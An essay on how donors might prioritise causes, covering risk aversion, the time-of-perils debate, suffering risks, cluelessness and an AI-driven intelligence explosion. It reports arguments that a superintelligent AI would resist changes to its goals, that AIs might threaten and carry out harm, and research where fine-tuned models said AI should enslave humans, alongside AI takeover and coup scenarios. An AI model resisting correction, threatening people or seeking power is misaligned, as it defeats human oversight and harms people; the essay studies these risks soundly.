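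Ambiguity aversion also tends to favour bed nets, because researchers have measured the nets' effects. Clatterbuck said the project had made her more averse to ambiguity, because so many estimates depended on whether a chance was one in a hundred thousand, one in a million or one in a billion, and she had no information to settle which it was.

She reported that speculative projects with a high risk of backfiring quickly become worse than doing nothing under difference-making or ambiguity aversion. If that risk is high enough, they can be worse than doing nothing even for a donor who wants to avoid the worst outcomes, because they might cause those outcomes. She tentatively ranked AI governance and testing among the safer options, a pause somewhat lower, and work on new abilities for AI agents lower still. Protective equipment and air filters also did well, because they are unlikely to make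 a pandemic worse and are useful even if no extinction-level pandemic comes.

Avoiding the worst can mean preventing a long future full of misery (a suffering risk) rather than extinction, since such a future could be worse. It can also mean favouring very numerous animals whose sentience is doubtful. Clatterbuck said that this attitude could lead a donor to give everything to shrimp, because it would be terrible if they were suffering, whereas a donor who wants to make a difference would rather help people. Hen campaigns were a safer choice, since Rethink Priorities found that they were never the worst option under any of the decision rules tested and rarely did net harm.

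Buchak (2023) argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that both risk and ambiguity can also be good reasons to split a donation. For example, if two charities each have an independent 50% chance of success, giving to both raises the chance of achieving something from 50% to 75%.

But difference-making risk aversion can lead donors to make choices that are strange for someone whose only aim is to help. Suppose a flood has a 50% chance of killing 100 people, and a donor could divert the river, which would prevent the flood if it was coming and cause it if it wasn't. Whether or not the donor diverts it, there is a 50% chance that 100 people die. But diverting the river might make the donor responsible for those deaths, so a donor with this aversion would leave it alone, even if diverting it also saved one other person for certain. Clatterbuck, who had found this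 attitude plausible for a while, said she was moving away from it.

### Thorstad's objection

Longtermists will object to counting only 180 years, because they think nearly all the value of survival comes later. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that people who think the risk of extinction is high can't easily make this objection. If they are right about the risk, humanity will face other dangers after surviving one, so the future it gains is probably short.

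Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives this century, it gets *v* for this century, then a 1 − *r* chance of another *v*, and so on:

value if we survive this century = *v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*/*r*

A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. Its value is

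gain = *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The level of risk cancels out of the gain, because a higher risk gives the project more to remove but shortens the expected future in proportion. With a risk of 20% and *f* equal to one tenth, the project raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. The future after surviving is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*. Removing all of this century's risk would gain only *v*.

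Now suppose the risk falls to 0.1% a century once this century is over. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/0.001, or 1,000*v*, and the same project gains 0.02 × 1,000*v* = 20*v*, which is 200 times as much as before. Philosophers use the name "time of perils" for this picture, in which humanity faces a brief dangerous period followed by lasting safety.

Thorstad objects to claims of astronomical value, but a project can be an excellent use of money without it. If *v* is 800 billion years of life (8 billion people living for 100 years each) and the risk stays constant at 20%, the 0.001-point cut from the earlier example gains 40 million years of life for $100 million, or $2.50 per year of life. Duffy's figure for bed nets works out to about $52. If the cut were one hundredth as large, the cost would be $250 and bed nets would be more cost-effective. So even if Thorstad is right, a donor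 still needs to know how much the project reduces the risk.

His result also depends on every century being equally valuable. If successive centuries are worth *v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on, the gain in the 20% example rises from 0.1*v* to 0.5*v*. Faster growth in value increases the gain further, especially if risk also falls. Arvo Muñoz Morán tried several paths for risk and value in another companion study. According to Clatterbuck, the future was 110 million times as valuable with a time of perils and value growing as the cube of time as it was with constant risk and constant value.

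People who expect the risk to fall usually cite TAI. If most of today's risk comes from AI, humanity may have to learn to control it only once. AI that reliably did what people wanted could then help to stop pandemics, prevent wars and guard against other AI systems. It might also speed up the settlement of space, after which no single disaster could reach everyone.

Thorstad considers the time of perils a questionable assumption. Work on extinction risk has astronomical value only if the risk later falls very far and stays low. If it falls from 20% to only 2% a century, the project in the example gains *v*, compared with 20*v* if it falls to 0.1%. On AI, he has argued that the idea of machines rapidly improving themselves far beyond human intelligence relies on implausible assumptions about growth, since good ideas get harder to find and bottlenecks slow progress.

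Rapid recent AI progress makes transformative AI (TAI) harder to dismiss. But defenders of the time of perils hypothesis need a much stronger claim, that extinction risk will stay around 0.1% for roughly a thousand centuries afterwards. A few years of better AI models provide almost no evidence for that. TAI might also make powerful weapons easier to build.

Still, the time of perils can dominate the calculation even for a donor who thinks it is probably false. A donor who gives it a 10% chance, and otherwise expects a constant 20% risk, gets an expected gain of 0.1 × 20*v* + 0.9 × 0.1*v*, or 2.09*v*. The time of perils contributes 2*v* of that.

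### The 2026 fund

Rethink Priorities (2026) faced this problem when it launched its Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026. The fund uses a newer model to divide donations among eight other funds working on health, animals and catastrophic risks. Its first payout was more than $700,000, according to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*, although the calculations assume a budget of $200 million.

Duffy wrote in a comment on the launch that the model largely assumes a time of perils. She called this a weakness, because the risk might stay flat or keep returning. To limit the effect of this and other contested assumptions, the model includes 14 worldviews that differ on animals, risk and the future. Five of them, with a combined weight of 30%, exclude everything more than 100 years away.

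The method of combining worldviews can matter as much as the views themselves. Suppose two worldviews have equal weight. Under the first, each dollar for AI safety does a million units of good and health spending does none. Under the second, each dollar for health does one unit and AI safety spending does none. Averaging their scores sends all the money to AI safety. Nash bargaining instead selects the split that maximizes the product of the two worldviews' gains. If AI safety gets a share *x*, that product is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), which is highest at one half, and replacing the million with any other positive number would not change the split. Rethink Priorities averages the allocations from several methods, including this one.

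A commenter put animal welfare's share of the resulting allocation at 46% and doubted that this made sense when AI was advancing so fast. Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, replied that the model already cut the value of all work outside AI safety by 40%, to account for possible extinction and the chance that AI would make the work pointless. He chose that figure by informally asking several people and using his own judgement. Raising the cut to 90% didn't give AI safety much more money, partly because long shots remain unattractive under a risk-averse worldview even when the alternatives get worse.

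Applying the same cut to everything was crude. In a discussion of Rethink Priorities' 2025 essay on short timelines, Clatterbuck argued against such general rules because AI can make some current projects more valuable. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model now has a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above or below 1, and treats extinction separately.

Even the inputs for proven charities can change a lot. In 2016 Karnofsky used an estimate of over 200 hens spared from cages per dollar. In a comment on Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, Duffy estimated about 10 for the new fund, with a range of 3.6 to 29. She gave equal weight to an outside evaluator's estimate for one charity and the charity's own estimate. Before combining them, she raised the charity's figure to allow for reforms that its campaigns had brought forward, then cut the result by 70%,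 a rough guess at how much less the next dollar would achieve than past dollars had.

Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* suggests that beliefs about animals' moral weight, risk and the far future affect the allocation at least as much as cost-effectiveness does, so the choice of worldviews matters a great deal. One critic worried that too many researchers had backgrounds in animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Davis disputed that description of the team and asked for specific objections to the published inputs. Publishing the inputs makes bias easier to find, but a donor who disagrees with them should rerun the model before relying on its allocation.

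### Tiny probabilities of huge value

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that any chance of a gain, however tiny, can be better than a large certain gain if the possible gain is big enough. Maximising expected value leads to fanaticism because halving the probability of a payoff and doubling its size leaves the expected value unchanged. Rethink Priorities found this effect in its 2023 model, where merely allowing for fast space settlement gave work to prevent extinction an extremely high expected value, almost regardless of how unlikely such settlement was.

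One argument for accepting fanaticism starts with a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and having a 99% chance of saving a million. Most people who want to save lives would take the second option. Multiplying the chance by 0.99 again and the lives by 1,000 again looks like another improvement, and so does every later step of the same kind. After 2,000 steps, the chance of saving anyone is about 2 in a billion. If each option is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say at which step a thousand times as many lives fails to make up for a 1% smaller chance, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

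The argument against it is that a donor trying to prevent extinction has to guess the probabilities, whereas in the chain they are given. If the payoff is large enough, that guess, the least reliable number in the calculation, decides where all the money goes. One of the fund's risk profiles addresses this by giving less weight to the top 2.5% of simulated results. That would discount the entire benefit of a project with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, including the one that saves lives at $1,250 each when only people alive today count.

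## Preventing the worst futures: the Center on Long-Term Risk

A donor who puts reducing suffering first can agree with Karnofsky about when TAI might arrive and still doubt that extinction is the outcome to prevent. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but nobody would be left to suffer. Some futures in which intelligent life survives and spreads through space could contain far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth.

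A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on that scale. A future can contain that much suffering without being bad on the whole. If 99% of a vast civilisation's members live wonderful lives and 1% live in agony, the 1% could outnumber everyone alive today.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a small research group that tries to prevent the worst futures. To meet its 2026 budget, it hoped to raise $400,000, about 0.1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026.

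### Gloor's case for starting with AI

Lukas Gloor gave the basic argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Most of the good that people do now fades as societies change. A superintelligent AI would try to keep its goals from being changed, because a change would make it less likely to achieve them. Its original goals might therefore shape the world for millions of years. It would also probably settle space, since more matter and energy help with almost any goal, and this would multiply the happiness and suffering at stake.

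Gloor answered the charge that this is just another bet on a tiny probability by pointing out that neither smarter-than-human AI nor space settlement needs new physics. That makes both plausible, but a donor can't infer from this how likely they are to lead to vast suffering, or how much a grant would change the odds.

Vinding (2018) shares Gloor's aim of reducing suffering but disputes his conclusion, and criticised the essay point by point in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. One weakness in Gloor's argument is the assumption that an AI's goals will last. Gloor later acknowledged that goals might become harder to preserve as AI systems grow more capable, or that several systems might compete for control. In either case, shaping the first systems would achieve less.

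### Conflict between AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk has argued that deliberately caused suffering is among the largest s-risks in expectation. For example, an AI trying to get resources from a rival might threaten whatever the rival cares about most. If the rival cares about people, the AI might threaten to make them suffer, and an AI that makes threats may sometimes carry them out.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* explains how even capable systems could end up in conflict by accident. Suppose two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and each needs time to check what the other has done. Both might lock in the demand before learning that the other has done the same. Together they would then have claimed 120% of the resource, and neither could back down.

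A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, however they would otherwise have bargained. DiGiovanni gives two main examples:

- In a simulated conflict, the parties bargain as before, but if they fail to agree they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.
- With a surrogate goal, an AI designs its successor to care about something new slightly more than about the original goal, so that threats target the new thing. If the successor most wanted to prevent some harmless pattern of lights, a rival that carried out its threat would waste electricity and hurt nobody.

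Neither method requires the parties to agree on what is fair. But making conflict less harmful could tempt each side to demand more, as insurance can make people careless. One possible solution is for an AI to make the same demands whether or not its rival joins the scheme. DiGiovanni and his colleagues have shown that, under certain assumptions, each AI would choose to take part. One of these assumptions is that the AIs can verify how the others would have behaved in different circumstances, and it isn't clear that real systems could do that.

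DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, so the work matters only if something goes wrong first. For example, a developer might adopt the sensible-looking rule that its AI can't change its goals without human approval. If a war had killed the humans, the AI could then never adopt a surrogate goal. The plan is to test current models for similar mistakes, work out the theory and persuade AI companies to leave their AIs able to use these methods. The Center on Long-Term Risk estimates that the equivalent of about 2.5 people work on this full-time. The problem is therefore very neglected, though that may partly reflect how hard it is to know whether the work will help.

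### Digital minds and cruelty

Vast suffering could also come from indifference. Factory farming causes enormous suffering mainly because people want cheap meat, though few want the animals to suffer. An AI settling space might likewise create huge numbers of digital workers that can suffer, because they are useful. It might run detailed simulations of evolution to learn how often intelligent life arises, and repeat millions of years of animal suffering in the process. Even an AI trying to create happy minds could create miserable ones if it measured happiness badly.

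All this depends on whether computers can have feelings, which also matters for proposals to make AI welfare a cause in its own right. Gloor thinks that many leading theories of mind allow for this, and that even a 5% chance would matter given how many such minds there could be.

Cruelty by those in control is a different danger because better technical control of AI could make it worse. An AI that obeyed a hateful government would give that government more power to hurt people. Gloor also imagines a settlement that gives every person, including sadists, a vast share of the universe to use as they like.

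The AI itself might be cruel. In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk studies how traits such as spite and sadism arise in language models. It would prefer a misaligned AI to be indifferent to people rather than malicious, a distinction that hardly matters to someone concerned only about extinction.

Some experiments suggest that AI models can become malicious without anyone intending it. In work listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on a single narrow task, writing insecure computer code without telling the user. On unrelated questions, the models sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans or gave malicious advice, with misaligned answers in up to half of cases. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 16% of the time after being trained only on unpopular tastes in things like music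 and architecture.

The group has also helped develop a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, researchers add an instruction to show the bad trait, and they remove it afterwards. The model then shows the trait less often than it would if trained without the instruction, perhaps because the instruction accounts for the bad behaviour, so training changes the model's general character less.

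A chatbot that gives nasty answers to test questions is still far from being a powerful AI that wants others to suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that no particular path to catastrophe stands out as likely, so it looks for research that would be useful in many scenarios.

### Four futures and two sets of values

Gloor calls a moral view "downside-focused" if, given the facts, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. He estimates that a view qualifies if it treats preventing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times more important than creating the best kind of happiness. The table shows, with invented figures, how much this weighting can matter. The fifth column subtracts suffering from happiness, and the last multiplies suffering by 100 before subtracting.

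| Future | Probability | Happiness | Suffering | Value with equal weight | Value with suffering × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mediocre | 56% | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Very good | 20% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Vast suffering | 4% | 0 | 100 | −100 | −10,000 |

One project cuts the chance of extinction from 20% to 19%. That percentage point goes to the other three futures in proportion to their probabilities: 70% to the mediocre future, 25% to the very good one and 5% to vast suffering. Another project cuts the chance of vast suffering from 4% to 3.9% and makes the mediocre future more likely instead.

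With equal weight, the gains are:

- preventing extinction: 0.01 × (0.7 × 9.9 + 0.25 × 100 − 0.05 × 100) = 0.27
- preventing vast suffering: 0.001 × (9.9 + 100) = 0.11

With suffering multiplied by 100, they are:

- preventing extinction: 0.01 × (0.7 × 0 + 0.25 × 100 − 0.05 × 10,000) = −4.75
- preventing vast suffering: 0.001 × (0 + 10,000) = 10

The ranking reverses, and preventing extinction now does harm, even though both donors agree on every probability and on what each project achieves.

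### Which projects rise and fall

The extinction row applies only if nothing takes humanity's place. That could be true after an engineered pandemic, but an AI that killed everyone might go on to settle space and create minds that suffer. Preventing AI takeover can therefore reduce suffering in a way that preventing a pandemic doesn't.

Gloor tentatively concluded that preventing extinction from pandemics or nuclear war is unpromising on downside-focused views, and may be slightly harmful. He guessed there was an 80–93% chance that such a catastrophe would only delay space settlement, because survivors would probably rebuild. Preventing it would still make settlement somewhat more likely, but a stable world may handle AI better than one that has had to rebuild. A project whose only effect was to help civilisation recover after a collapse seemed worse to him, because it would make settlement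 more likely and the rebuilt civilisation might have worse values.

AI alignment, the attempt to make AI pursue the goals people intend, is harder to judge. An AI that cared about suffering would avoid causing it, even when doing so hindered its other aims. But an AI that almost shared our values could be worse than one with unrelated goals, because it might create trillions of minds and get their welfare wrong, while the other might create few. Gloor rated alignment work as roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers ignore this risk, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid it. He favoured AI systems that people can still correct, and thought early systems shouldn't try to pursue a complete specification of human values. He was especially keen on policies that prevent developers from racing each other.

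### How likely and how bad?

Many readers will think a 4% chance of vast suffering is far too high, since people generally want good futures and the very worst ones require things to go wrong in very specific ways. Gloor replies that there are many such ways, so the total can be significant even if each is unlikely. He thought a near-ideal future was about 40 times less likely than the whole range of futures in which space settlement produces much less happiness. But most futures in that range don't involve vast suffering, and he considered futures as bad as the last row very rare.

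In the example, suppose the chance of vast suffering is *s* instead of 4%, the difference is added to the chance of the mediocre future, and the second project still reduces *s* by a fortieth. With suffering multiplied by 100, preventing extinction gains 0.25 − 125*s*, while preventing vast suffering gains 250*s*. Preventing extinction is better if *s* is below about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,500. A downside-focused donor who thinks vast suffering is less likely than that should fund the same project as the other donor.

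That threshold holds only if the very good future contains no suffering. If it contains 99 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, its value in the last column drops from 100 to −1, and preventing extinction no longer has any upside for this donor. It seems odd to call such a future worse than an empty universe, and for many people that will be enough reason to reject the hundredfold weight.

The case for giving suffering extra weight is that extreme pain seems urgent in a way that missing out on joy doesn't. Gloor takes seriously the reply that this may be an accident of evolution. Natural selection may have limited constant bliss more strongly than extreme pain, because an animal in bliss might not eat. If so, future technology might create happiness as intense as the worst suffering. This possibility makes today's experience a poor guide to weighing the extremes, though it doesn't refute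 the downside-focused view.

### Cooperating with other moral views

A downside-focused donor has good reason not to act on the negative figure in the table, because most people want humanity to survive and groups with different values can achieve more by cooperating than by working against each other. Gloor argued that downside-focused altruists shouldn't increase extinction risk and should look for projects that many moral views support. Preventing vast suffering is one such project, since it is good under both sets of values. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes the same case for designing AI systems to be more cooperative.

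Some effective altruists argue for preventing extinction first, because our descendants will know more and can decide whether to settle space. Gloor replies that wise and careful descendants would avoid most of the worst futures anyway, so the worry is that nobody like that will be in control. This is a strong reply for a donor who takes downside-focused views seriously, although it doesn't remove all the value of keeping options open.

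### When nobody can tell good effects from bad

Because of near misses, a donor may not know whether an alignment grant makes vast suffering more or less likely. Many other projects have similarly uncertain long-run effects, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes an easy form of the problem from a hard one. Helping someone across a road might delay a driver and so change who is born over the following centuries, but we have no reason to expect the change to be bad rather than good. She thinks we can ignore such effects. The hard form arises when there are serious arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Bed nets save children and may change the size of the population, which could help or harm later generations.

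DiGiovanni argues that anyone trying to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times, faces the hard form. To justify choosing one action over another on those grounds, we need reason to think that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give the chosen action the higher expected value. He thinks our grasp of the consequences is too vague to provide such a reason, because we have never thought of some outcomes and can describe the others only roughly.

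Suppose an alignment grant could cut the chance of vast suffering by 0.02 percentage points or raise it by the same amount. With suffering multiplied by 100, the grant's expected value could be anything from −2 to +2. DiGiovanni thinks picking one number from this range would be arbitrary, so the grant is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, and not exactly as good either. If the two were equally good, any added benefit would make the grant better, but a certain benefit of 0.1 only moves the range to −1.9 to +2.1, which still includes harm.

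DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether unknown effects are good or bad is no reason to assume they cancel out exactly, and that discovering one new effect would upset the balance. Greaves and MacAskill argue that being unaware of some outcomes is no more fundamental an obstacle than ordinary uncertainty. They think people can reasonably expect some actions, including guiding the development of AI, to improve the long-run future.

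Others defend relying on a best guess if it is at least slightly better than chance. But nobody has checked such guesses against results a million years later, and the considerations people happen to think of may be a biased sample.

In August 2026 the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* invited responses to DiGiovanni. One of them, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it is unclear where a best guess stops being good enough, since people choose careers and medical treatments without knowing all the consequences and aren't clueless about those. DiGiovanni replies that in ordinary decisions we understand the causes fairly well and have a record of success, but have neither advantage when judging our effects on the whole future. That seems right about the distant future, even if nobody can draw an exact line. DiGiovanni's argument is much weaker against claims about the next few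 decades, where forecasters can find out how often they are wrong.

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, a 2025 paper listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni and three other researchers propose a way to act despite cluelessness. They suggest setting aside the beneficiaries for whom we can't tell which option is best, then choosing what is best for the rest. One drawback is that this method can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. They conclude that it favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. Bed nets would do well by that standard, and so might AI safety work that is good value for people alive today.

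This is an awkward result for a group that exists to prevent suffering in the distant future. It has responded by looking for projects that seem good despite deep uncertainty and by studying how its own work could backfire. When it tests how AI models bargain, for instance, it concentrates on clear mistakes in reasoning rather than changing how they bargain in general. This lowers the risk of side effects but can't rule out unforeseen ones.

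## Beyond AI takeover: Forethought's wider list of problems

The Center on Long-Term Risk is unusual in looking beyond survival. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability once AI does the work of improving AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that some problems besides alignment will arrive before any AI that could solve them. It therefore disagrees with the many people who expect superintelligent AI and think almost everything depends on alignment. They believe that AI will take over if alignment fails, and that if it succeeds, people can ask the AI to solve whatever problems are left.

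Their argument starts with a forecast that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse first estimate how fast AI's total capacity for research is growing. They estimate that the cost of running models is falling roughly tenfold a year. In late 2022 it cost $20 to process a million tokens (fragments of text) with GPT-3.5, and by early 2025 a better model could do it for about $0.04. The computing power available to run models is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends would let companies run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

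Forethought checks the tenfold figure against trends in training. Each year, the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the amount needed about threefold. Together, these multiply to more than tenfold. The 4.5-fold estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 11.8 for 2022 to 2024.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about 80, since AI effort doubles in under three months and human effort in about 18 years.

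This growth makes little difference to total research while AI contributes only a small part of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it fairly likely that AI will match all human researchers combined within a decade or two. (They define AGI as AI that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.) They then consider two scenarios for the ten years after AI catches up:

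| Yearly growth after AI matches human researchers | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5× | 5× |
| Computing power for running models | 2× | 2.5× |
| AI research effort | 5× | 25× |
| Total growth over ten years | 10 million× | 100 trillion× |

Doubling research effort less than doubles the pace of progress, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first and often duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard growth model that includes both effects to calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require effort to grow 600-fold over that decade. Effort growing at 4% a year increases only about fiftyfold in a century. The compressed decade requires a larger increase because it begins at the old pace, so most of the progress has to come near the end.

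Even the conservative scenario far exceeds 600, and in the model it produces more than 300 years of progress. The scenario doesn't require a software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms and each doubling of research effort at least doubles their performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse give such a loop roughly even odds.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

The argument depends most on the assumption that AI can largely make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder. The model treats research as pure thought, but a drug trial takes months however clever its designers are. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by requiring ten times as much growth in research effort, about 10,000-fold after rounding up. Their conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of 1,000.

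The factor of ten is a guess, and the conclusion depends on how much experiments slow research. Suppose each tenfold increase in thinking only triples useful research effort, because experiments can't keep up. A 10 million-fold increase is seven tenfold steps, so useful effort rises by 3⁷, or about 2,200-fold, well above the 600-fold the forecast needs. If each step only doubles useful effort, the total is 2⁷, or 128-fold, which is too little. The forecast fails if the multiplier is below about 2.5, and nobody has measured it for anything close to this much extra thinking.

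MacAskill and Moorhouse offer several reasons for optimism. AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. It could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and eventually run others with robots. They also point out that fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance enormously even if medicine didn't advance at all. But a century of progress in mathematics wouldn't by itself produce the drone armies and new weapons they worry about.

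Thorstad's doubts about rapid self-improvement apply here too. The growth model already includes his point that good ideas get harder to find, so the disagreement is mainly about bottlenecks. Yarrow, a commenter on MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), disputes an earlier step, the arrival of AGI, and puts the chance of it within seven years below 0.1%. One of Yarrow's reasons is that AGI would have to learn from as few examples as a person does. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that language models seem to learn very inefficiently, using perhaps 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain does by adulthood, but they see this as a sign of how much room there is to improve. Progress since Yarrow wrote makes odds as low as 0.1% hard to defend, though it is weaker evidence about bottlenecks in laboratories.

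### The list of challenges

Faster technological progress is a problem because people and institutions don't speed up with it. If the events of the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the US government would have made a much riskier choice if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

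MacAskill and Moorhouse use the name "grand challenges" for developments that could greatly change how well the future goes. They list:

- AI takeover, which they discuss only briefly because others have covered it well
- new means of destruction, such as engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and far larger nuclear arsenals
- concentration of power
- lock-in of values
- digital minds, including whether AI systems can suffer and what rights they should have
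- claims to resources in space
- competition that rewards whoever takes the most risks, or pushes people to hand ever more decisions to AI
- AI persuasion that damages public reasoning, and failure to use AI that could improve it
- abundance that people fail to achieve or to share
- problems that nobody has thought of yet

Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse or change sides. An army of drones and robots that obeyed one person would remove that check. A foreign enemy might hack such an army, an employee of the company that built it might hide instructions in its software, or an elected leader might use it to stay in office. If robots could build more robots without human workers, a leading AI company might be able to create an army from scratch.

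Power could also concentrate without violence. Suppose two countries follow the same path of economic growth, but one is a year ahead. If output doubles every year, the leader's economy is always twice as big as the follower's. But if growth accelerates, so that output doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and grows eightfold in the third, the leader's economy becomes twice as big, then four times, then eight times.

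MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest reducing these risks by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and by designing AI systems to refuse to help with extreme grabs for power, even legal ones. Some measures against one challenge make another worse. For instance, combining all AGI development in a single project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would concentrate a great deal of power.

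Lock-in is about how long power or values last. Regimes usually change eventually because rulers die, supporters lose faith or rivals defeat them. A regime that relied on AI could copy its most loyal servants exactly and keep them indefinitely. It could also use AI to search everyone's messages for signs of dissent, although the same surveillance might catch a terrorist making a pathogen.

Values can be locked in without a dictator. Two countries might program their armies to enforce a treaty forever, and both might come to regret it. Parents might use future brain technology to ensure their children never question the family's religion. A world government might begin as a sensible way to stop an arms race and then keep a bad constitution for a very long time, with no rival state to challenge it. As with Gloor's argument about AI goals, it is uncertain whether values would stay fixed as more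 capable systems replaced older ones, but even a few centuries of lock-in under a cruel regime would be terrible.

### What to leave to later AI systems

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people should leave some problems for later. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand can help only until it does. They recommend working on a problem now if at least one of these conditions holds:

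- The problem will arrive before AI that can solve it.
- An opportunity to deal with the problem will close before such AI arrives.
- Early work would make AI's help available sooner or to more people, or improve its quality.

A coup carried out with AI meets the first condition. It would probably require less capable AI than a takeover by AI itself, because people who already have some power would be helping. The coup's leaders would then control any superintelligence, so nobody else could ask it to restore democracy.

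It also meets the second condition, since it is easier to agree to share power before anyone knows who will have it. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20% chance of ending up with all the world's power and resources. It should prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because most countries would much rather have that than gamble on everything and probably get nothing. Once it has won, the same agreement would require it to give up 80% of what it holds. This is a good reason to negotiate early, but MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such a promise credible would be very hard.

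Atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place, is a problem to leave for later. It could produce dangerous weapons, but it will probably arrive late in the period of rapid progress, when AI could study the dangers much faster than people can today. MacAskill and Moorhouse would still like a few people to learn about it, in case it affects other problems.

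Settling other star systems is just as distant, but it meets the second condition because governments may reach major new agreements on space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. A more ordinary problem meets the third condition. In early 2025, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best public AI models. Changing the security and purchasing rules could take years, so it makes sense to start before officials urgently need the help.

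### The Better Futures calculation

Most of these challenges affect how good the future is if humanity survives, rather than whether it survives. MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays use figures of an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of its potential. On those figures, quality is by far the larger problem, since raising the 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

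The result depends heavily on the two inputs. If *S* is the chance of survival and *F* is the share of its potential that a surviving future reaches, then

size of the quality problem ÷ size of the survival problem = *S*(1 − *F*) ÷ *F*(1 − *S*)

The ratio is 36 for MacAskill's figures. Forethought considers values from 1.9 (when *S* is 65% and *F* is 50%) to 9,801 (when *S* is 99% and *F* is 1%), and settles on something like 100. The ratio is above 1 whenever *S* is greater than *F*. As MacAskill pointed out in the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, this means that someone who puts *F* at 10% will find the quality problem larger unless they put the risk to survival at 90% or more.

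These figures measure the size of the two problems, not what a grant can achieve. Suppose a grant for safety removes a thousandth of the risk to survival, which adds 0.00002 to the expected value of the future. A grant of the same size for improving the future adds the same amount if it closes one 36,000th of the gap between 10% and 100%. If it closes less than that, the safety grant is better, even though it addresses the smaller problem.

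Forethought guesses that work on the quality of the future is also 10 to 100 times more neglected. Multiplying that by its figure of 100 for size gives a 1,000- to 10,000-fold advantage before accounting for tractability. Yet MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable. Either work on quality is far less tractable or these multiplied guesses deserve a heavy discount, and both are probably true to some extent.

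Forethought gives good reasons to expect these problems to be less tractable. Nearly everyone wants to avoid being killed. Based on the value the US government puts on a life, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Few people care as much about how distant galaxies get used, and some may oppose rights for AI systems because those rights would cost them money. A foundation can buy protective equipment or fund alignment research on its own, whereas rules for space need many governments to agree. New fields also take years to become useful, so this work looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

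### MacAskill's proposal for the movement

In October 2025 MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, proposed changing what the movement works on. He had noticed some people treating it as a relic that had served its purpose by drawing attention to AI, and others wanting it to return to global health and animal welfare. He thought it should instead help to make the whole transition to a world with AGI go well, while keeping its existing causes. His illustrative list added:

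- the character of AI systems, meaning how they should behave and what values they should have
- the welfare of digital minds
- economic and political rights for AI systems
- AI persuasion and its effects on public reasoning
- AI tools for better reasoning and cooperation
- coups carried out with AI
- the preservation of democracy
- gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly hand control of society to AI
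- the governance of space
- suffering risks
- research on overall strategy

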